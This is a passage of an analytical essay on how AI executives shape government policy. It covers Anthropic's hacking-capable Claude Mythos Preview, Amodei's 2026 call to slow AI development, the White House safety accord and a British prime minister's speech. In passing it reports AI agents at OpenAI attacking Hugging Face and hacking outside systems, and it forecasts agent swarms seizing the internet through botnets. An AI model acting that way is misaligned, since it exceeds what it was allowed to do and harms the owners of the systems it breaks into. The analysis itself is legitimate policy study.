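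Executives can also tell governments things that nobody outside the company knows, such as what an unreleased model did in testing. A few weeks' notice might give a government time to protect its computers. But the company controls which facts officials see, much as the Federal Bureau of Narcotics controlled which facts they saw about organised crime.

The head of an AI company can also offer to hold back a model. An official can accept the offer without a new law, which makes the warning much easier to act on. But the official may be tempted to settle for what the company offers, even if the danger calls for more or the offer includes buying the company's product.

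The least visible use of access is to influence how officials describe the problem. Ministers who have never thought about superintelligence need words for it, and they may borrow the first ones they hear. Those words affect which policies they favour. Officials who think of AI as a race against China, for example, will be reluctant to slow American companies down.

### The meetings of 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Officials seem to have done much of the warning. According to a White House summary (2023), they held the meeting "to share concerns about the risks associated with AI", including risks to safety, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. The summary does not mention extinction. President Biden dropped by and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous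 danger", according to the Associated Press' *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks*. Neither account shows that the executives changed anyone's mind. Consumer, labour and civil rights leaders also had access, and discussed AI with Harris that July, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023).

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis on 24 May. In a joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they reported discussing risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". This is somewhat better evidence of influence, because the meeting put existential risk on a government's agenda six days before the one-sentence statement on extinction came out. But it is unclear from the joint statement who raised the subject. The executives also agreed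 to work with Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, which already had £100 million of public money. That agreement may have mattered more than anything they said about extinction, because the taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which tests the companies' models.

The clearest sign that the warnings affected officials' language came that September, when von der Leyen (2023) read out the extinction statement word for word in her annual address to the European Parliament and attributed it to "leading AI developers, academics and experts". Three days earlier, in her *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), she had called it "telling" that even the makers of AI were asking for regulation. She seems to have been impressed that AI's developers were among those worried about it.

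However, von der Leyen could have read the sentence online without a private meeting. Kayser-Bril suggests that politicians found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias. Von der Leyen's policies also changed less than her language. She urged Parliament to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years earlier. She wanted a global panel like the IPCC that included technology companies, and she offered AI start-ups time on Europe's public supercomputers, which would help them build AI faster.

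### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and did not plan to make it generally available because it was so good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to have similar models before long.

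Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The restriction could give defenders only a temporary lead. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, expected rivals to have comparable systems within months, and Chinese open-weight models to catch up a year to 18 months after that.

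Anthropic had also been briefing American officials about the model. In its announcement, the company called the new hacking abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Officials could accept the warning about software without accepting this argument about international competition.

US officials responded unusually quickly. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gathered Wall Street leaders to warn them about it and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell called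 the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's talks with the government. That is probably right, because officials could hardly have organised the meeting in response to an announcement made the same day, although it would have been easier to arrange because many of the bankers were in Washington anyway.

Canadian regulators also discussed the model with bank executives, according to CP24 (2026), and the European Commission held talks with Anthropic. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials, including the chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

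The best evidence of Anthropic's influence comes from people who disliked the company. David Sacks, who had accused it of fear-mongering in 2025, said on his podcast that people always had to ask whether its warnings were part of a "Chicken Little routine", but he thought this warning was "more on the real side", as Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), an unnamed official accuses Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to find friends in the government, and adds, "They're succeeding." Federal agencies were asking to use Mythos while the administration was trying to blacklist Anthropic.

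The warning also helped Anthropic's business. The Miami Herald reported that senior officials urged Wall Street leaders to use Mythos, which amounts to a government recommendation of the product. Some of this interest came from the model's abilities and would have existed no matter how Anthropic described them. For example, an official in charge of protecting the electricity grid has good reason to want the best tool for finding its weaknesses.

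### How the claims held up

Outsiders at first had to take much of this on trust. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that Anthropic was boasting about a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing cryptographic hashes for many of the flaws that were still unfixed. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It reveals nothing useful about the document, but once the company publishes the details, anyone can use the hash to check that it has not changed them.

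In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates two skills that Anthropic had claimed together: finding a flaw and writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Epoch combined about 15 tests, mostly of the second skill, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

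Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing, and older models might also have found many of those flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

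Epoch concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", and that wide release would probably force people to fix software much faster. Anthropic was therefore right about one skill and may have overstated its progress in the other. Its claims were fairly accurate for a company describing its own product, and more accurate than OpenAI's claims about GPT-2.

### How this differs from an extinction warning

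Anthropic's announcement was a warning about a specific danger, and it came with evidence. The table compares it with a typical extinction warning.

| | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Extinction warning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | A model that already existed | Mostly models that nobody has built yet |
| Main evidence | Software flaws that others could examine and repair | Arguments, and misbehaviour by weaker models |
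| What listeners can do | Repair software and tighten security | Disputed, from careful building to a complete halt |
| If they wait for proof | Serious damage, much of it repairable | Possibly no one left to act |

A bank executive could act on the Mythos warning without agreeing with Amodei about anything else. Sacks did much the same, limiting his praise to hacking and to "this case". The last row of the table is a point in favour of the people who warn of extinction, because they cannot wait for the kind of proof Anthropic had in April.

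Mythos should make extinction warnings slightly more believable, because it is evidence that a dangerous ability can arrive earlier than expected and that Anthropic noticed and told people. But breaking into computers is only one step in most extinction scenarios. The model would also have to pursue harmful aims and overcome the people trying to stop it, and a list of repaired software flaws is not evidence of either.

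### The Pentagon and the Federal Trade Commission

Access lasts only as long as officials allow it, as Oppenheimer learned in 1954. While Bessent was warning the banks about Mythos, the Pentagon was trying to get rid of Anthropic's products. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use it for any purpose it considered lawful. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth moved to treat Anthropic itself as a threat to national security by declaring it a "supply chain risk", which no American company had been before.

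Anthropic challenged the label in two courts and got opposite results. In August a judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label, which the Pentagon had based on a different rule. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A company's control over its models lets it offer a government something useful, but here that control was also the reason the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic.

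The dispute was about weapons and surveillance and had little to do with extinction. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, went on working with Anthropic despite it, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). But other suppliers will have noticed that they can lose government contracts by insisting on safety limits.

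The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, put a different kind of pressure on the companies in October by demanding documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the demands to growing public concern about frontier models. On 26 October, the day Anthropic pitched its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

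A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that anyone broke the law. But both companies had disclosed safety incidents that summer, and executives may conclude it is safer to disclose less. The public still benefits, because investigators can demand documents that a company would not volunteer at a friendly briefing.

### Executives on the other side

Other executives besides Amodei had access to the White House. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) links that order to the alarm over Mythos. Under the draft, companies might have shared new models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

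Sacks, Zuckerberg and Musk had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor reported that OpenAI had supported the order but that the three men had persuaded the White House to drop it. Musk denied this and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. One of Axios' sources said Trump "just hates regulation", so the men's influence is hard to separate from his own views.

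On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It also directs officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks had secured the shorter period and argued against making the scheme compulsory.

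Sacks said in April that people should take Mythos seriously, and two months later he helped to limit the government's response. An official can accept that a danger is real and still reject the measure that the person warning about it wants. Executives who disagree with Amodei also continued to have access to the government. Zuckerberg and Huang were on the guest list for Trump's White House meeting with AI leaders on 29 September, according to Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development*.

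### Public evaluators

A government that can test models itself is better able to contradict an AI company, or to choose between two companies that disagree. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The institute tested Mythos on hacking puzzles that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

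These results support Anthropic's claim of a large improvement, but the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute said it therefore could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. A minister who heard only from Anthropic would have had to think of that question alone. Because the institute has tested models since 2023, it can also compare a new model with its predecessors and competitors.

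The British institute's American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on the companies' cooperation. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Epoch notes that some early tests of Mythos used a weaker version than the one Anthropic gave its partners. In the British institute's first evaluation, Mythos could not complete a second simulated network, of industrial equipment, but the partners' version later did so in three of ten attempts. Mythos was also still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computing, so its scores are best read as a minimum.

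The institute measured what Mythos could do when people told it to attack. Extinction warnings usually depend on whether a model would attack without instructions, which is harder to test, particularly if the model can recognise a test. Public evaluators can tell a minister a good deal about a model's abilities before its release, but they have no power to block the release.

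## The call for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down, an idea he had described as "fundamentally untenable" in January. The call drew a quicker and more public response than most warnings from AI executives. Within three weeks, two rival executives had agreed with him, President Trump had rejected the idea, and six companies had signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House.

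### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. He noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

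He worried that within 6 to 12 months a "swarm" of cooperating agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's had been but more capable, could take over the entire internet. It would use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the potential damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

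This warning describes a lesser harm than extinction, and it is much more specific than the one-sentence statement Amodei signed in 2023. It includes a mechanism, a rough cost and a period that starts in March 2027. But Amodei wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of this, so he would not be proved wrong if it did not happen in 2027. News coverage lost some of that caution. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, wrote that Amodei was warning of potentially devastating consequences within months unless development slowed.

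The forecast assumes that agents will become more capable faster than companies can improve the agents' behaviour or defenders can repair the internet's weak points. Anthropic had given defenders a head start with Mythos Preview that spring. But METR doubted that Anthropic's methods could reliably detect misalignment, so a company might not know whether its next agents behaved better.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause. He thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models, he wrote, are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. If a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two before models became critically capable, he thought they could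 greatly reduce the risk. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on companies spending the extra time on safety. If a company trained its models more slowly but moved the spare researchers to product work, the delay would do little to improve safety.

His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. In the first, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

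Anthropic committed only to the first step. Franzen (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that this did not require the company to pause or slow any of its own training. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes his plan sound slightly stronger than it is, because a bank supervisor works for the state and has legal powers, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

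The commitment still has some value as a signal. An outsider who works alongside the staff for months is much harder to mislead than one who reads a report, so a company with something to hide would be less willing to let such a person in. The commitment also makes the rest of the plan more practical, because rival companies would be unlikely to trust each other to respect a speed limit if nobody could see inside. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise would not rely on each other's word about atomic weapons in 1946.

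### Rivals, officials and critics

Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier". He said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk also responded favourably. The three men compete for the same customers and researchers and have often attacked one another, but all of them now said publicly that their industry was moving too fast.

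Altman's promise is the best evidence for Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which a careful company shames or tempts its rivals into copying it. But promises are easy to make, and other news about OpenAI that month was less reassuring. On 29 September, while Altman was presenting products designed to make AI more independent, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI had also paused some of its training twice by then, so its conduct that autumn can be read either generously or cynically.

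President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown the day after Amodei published it. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) explains the administration's reasoning that if American leadership in technology is vital to national security, then slowing American AI is itself dangerous. Nathan Sears predicted this kind of conflict over what counts as the threat. Amodei had presented the technology as the threat, the administration presented losing the lead over China as the threat, and the national security argument prevailed in the White House.

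Amodei had tried to avoid that contest. He promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice America's lead, and he has consistently wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Trump's answer suggests that officials who see AI as a race find it hard to accept a slowdown, even one paired with measures to hold China back.

David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering a year earlier, replied that the companies were free to slow down. This is a fair reply to any executive who says that development is too fast but carries on at the same speed, and Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to train its next model more slowly. But it does less to answer Amodei's argument that a company slowing down alone would mostly lose its place to others.

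Sacks also did not address the legal problem. Each company was free to slow down by itself, but agreeing with its competitors to do so could be illegal. Amodei had written that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support, and chatbot subscribers filed their antitrust lawsuit six days after the essay. By treating the speed of development as a business decision, Sacks also desecuritized it, since a company that wants to sell its product later does not need emergency help from the state.

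Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. The columnist Parmy Olson found the warning too weak. Her criticism is understandable, since a commitment to give some evaluators access is a small response to the threat of a swarm taking over the internet.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, and called the existing race a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But he objected to the call coming from Amodei, noting that Anthropic was winning that race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. He thought people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

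Amodei gave Karpf some support by promising that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which for the leading company means keeping its lead. A slowdown could still benefit the public, but the leading companies' commercial interest in it is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants governments to take part and wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology. He and Karpf differ mainly over how much to trust the companies until governments act.

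### The White House accord

Trump had lunch with technology executives on 29 September. Afterwards he answered reporters' questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour, with the executives lined up behind him, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He announced an agreement that he called "almost like a constitution".

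Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has a page of text and a page of signatures. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Musk for xAI and Sundar Pichai for Google signed it. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI because Altman was on stage at the company's conference.

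The fullest account of its terms is by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should take four steps:

1. Set up internal controls that monitor what the models can do and how well they behave, including any risk of cyberattacks or of biological and chemical harm. The companies should also make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
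2. Have an internal team check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board of directors receive reports from all these people and oversee the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them whether or not that happened.

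Large banks already manage risk in much this way, with internal controls, a team that checks them, auditors and a board committee. The arrangement is sensible and would improve any company that lacked part of it, but none of the four steps requires anyone to slow down. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

Trump said the accord was "morally binding" and that the companies would police each other because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described it as a set of voluntary commitments (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry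 accord*).

Trump's point about self-interest has some force, since a company whose model caused a disaster could go bankrupt. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so the risk of bankruptcy gives it no additional reason to prevent a disaster that would do a hundred times that much damage to the world.

Amodei, who had wanted a slowdown, called the accord only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Zuckerberg told reporters about "robust internal controls", and Huang said that trust and innovation "are not in conflict" and that safety is how companies earn trust. Huang had previously rejected the danger outright, comparing AI to a microwave oven, but now he and Zuckerberg both treated safety as part of making a good product, which any company can support without agreeing that humanity is at risk.

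Outside reactions depended largely on what people thought of self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) said the accord was in many ways a positive step but left questions open. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the companies could still decide how much oversight they would have and what it would cover. One company could let its auditor spend a year watching how it trains models while another gave its auditor a week with a summary, and both could say they had kept their word.

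The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), had to explain that the accord's title referred to AI in general. For years, people who warned of extinction had used "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than humans. Under the order, agencies would use the same word for any AI, including a program that sorts mail. Whatever Trump intended, this makes the warning harder to state in official language.

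Trump was probably thinking about voters and donors as well. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and many communities objected to new data centres, which he defended at the same appearance. In 2025, AI executives and investors had been among the largest individual donors to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him. Brockman and his wife had given it $25 million. This doesn't prove that money influenced the accord, and Trump disliked regulation before he met most of these donors.

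### What had happened by December

At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which he reported progress and asked for more. He wrote that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, so the company had kept the one promise it made alone within about eleven weeks. Their work should also help with a weakness in METR's October review, which had to rely on Anthropic's own account of its models. The real test of the arrangement will be whether the evaluators can publish findings that embarrass the company.

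Amodei also credited the accord with advocating "similar steps across the industry", which gives it too much credit. An auditor who assesses whether a company's controls work may never see a training run, and the accord includes no promise to give anyone the access an employee has. Altman had promised such access at OpenAI, and had said in September that the company would "have more to share soon".

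Trump told reporters on 29 September that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. He named no members, and the accord does not depend on such a board, since it calls for committees of the companies' own boards. Wheeler found that nobody outside the companies decides how much checking is enough, and a public board could have filled that role.

There was more progress with China than Trump's first answer had suggested. In September, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, but it suggests that both governments see some danger of mistaking an AI accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, years before they agreed to limit their missiles.

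After receiving a voluntary accord, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over all the work of improving itself, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily and hoped to make those steps more formal over time.

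He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also admitted that being ahead lets Anthropic pull others towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the company's record justifies this strategy, but he gave no estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up the field.

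### What the public thought

In surveys, most Americans agreed with at least part of the warning. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken on 17–20 September, a few days after the essay, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. According to The Straits Times, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society.

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, published a survey on 8 October in which 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Quinnipiac University's September poll came closest to asking about extinction. In that poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to a comparison of surveys that Our World in Data published in November.

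The two 73% figures measure different things. One is about whether companies have done enough and covers any serious harm to society. The other is about survival, but it combines people who are very worried with those who are only somewhat worried, and a person can be somewhat worried about something they think very unlikely. The gap between the 64% who think AI is moving too fast and the 55% who would welcome a slowdown could reflect different samples and questions, or it could come from people who dislike the speed but fear that China would carry on.

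These polls cannot show that Amodei persuaded anyone, because the summer's incidents had been in the news for weeks and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic four days before the essay. The polls also don't measure what people would give up for a slowdown. People may worry about AI as they did about nuclear war, which they seldom ranked among their country's biggest problems.

In October, Hiscott and Hendrycks reported on the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding that governments reach an international agreement to slow AI down. Amodei had put such an agreement last on his list and considered it the hardest item.

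Paul Roe's distinction between moral support and a formal mandate fits the American response well. The public largely shared Amodei's concern, but the president refused to support binding limits.

### A prime minister makes the same case

On 30 November Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. This was also the first of the two dangers that had changed Amodei's mind. The Prime Minister's Office titled its announcement "We need to draw a line in the sand".

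Burnham is a more typical securitizing actor than Amodei. He holds public office and can propose laws. He has no shares in an AI company, so there is no reason to suspect him of advertising a product, although he may want credit for leading an international effort. But he lacks control over the models, since most of the leading companies are American and answer first to the US government.

Burnham's requests were nevertheless about as modest as Amodei's. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. In September, a parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill, but *Business Quarter* reported in December that he wanted international principles to come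 first.

That order is hard to reconcile with a tipping point that may be near. A prime minister with a majority can usually pass a law at home faster than he can get the United States and China to agree on a text. Burnham could reply that a British law would do little about models trained elsewhere, and that acting alone might drive companies away. Amodei gives much the same reason for not slowing down alone, so governments face the same problem as companies.

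In Britain, too, voluntary promises were easier to get than laws. In early December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, King Charles started the process by inviting people to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and a non-profit foundation drafted the text. Four of the five companies had signed the White House accord two months earlier.

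The table compares the two calls using the parts of securitization theory.

| | Amodei, 12 September | Burnham, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's main advantage | Control over one company's models | Public office |
| Threat declared | Agent swarms that could take over the internet in 6–12 months | AI that improves itself without human direction |
| Measure demanded | Outside evaluators, joint limits on speed, coordination between states | International agreement on human control |
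| Audience's answer | Altman and Musk agreed, Trump refused, and much of the public shared the concern | G20 governments have yet to negotiate |
| Rules suspended | None | None |
| Rules made | A voluntary accord with no limit on speed | None yet, though a Cabinet committee is planned |

### Failure, partial success or ordinary politics?

By the standard of the 1998 book, Amodei's move failed because nobody took emergency action that broke established rules. The closest his plan came to an extraordinary measure was permission for competitors to agree on how fast to develop their products, which antitrust law would normally make very risky. The government did not grant it. Sears's theory explains the refusal well, because the administration already had a different threat in mind, which a slowdown would have made worse.

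Someone who thinks securitization can succeed by degrees could call the result a partial success. Sixteen days after rejecting a slowdown, Trump signed a document calling for outside audits of frontier models. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had spent years playing down the danger, signed it too. Anthropic has let evaluators work inside the company and cited the threat as its reason. This meets Rita Floyd's test of changed behaviour, although the change is small compared with a takeover of the internet.

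It is uncertain how much of this Amodei caused. The accord's clause about models that hack into other systems seems to be a response to the summer's incidents, and OpenAI had disclosed its agents' behaviour on government websites only four days before the meeting. With an election coming and voters worried, the president might have wanted a signing ceremony even if Amodei had written nothing. The evaluators are easier to credit to him, because Anthropic announced them in the essay and Altman copied the promise the same day.

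The episode also looks much like ordinary politics. An executive published a proposal, competitors supported it, opponents objected, and the government offered a weaker version that everyone could sign. The executive then outlined a law. Ole Wæver would probably prefer this to an emergency, since nobody met in secret to suspend the rules and critics such as Karpf could attack the plan without anyone calling them reckless.

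Whether ordinary politics is fast enough depends on whether Amodei's forecast is right. Congress often takes years to pass a major law, and the period he warned about begins in March 2027. If he is wrong about the timing, legislators can debate his five principles at their usual speed and will probably write a better law as a result. If he is right, the main protections in place when the period begins will be the measures companies have chosen to take.
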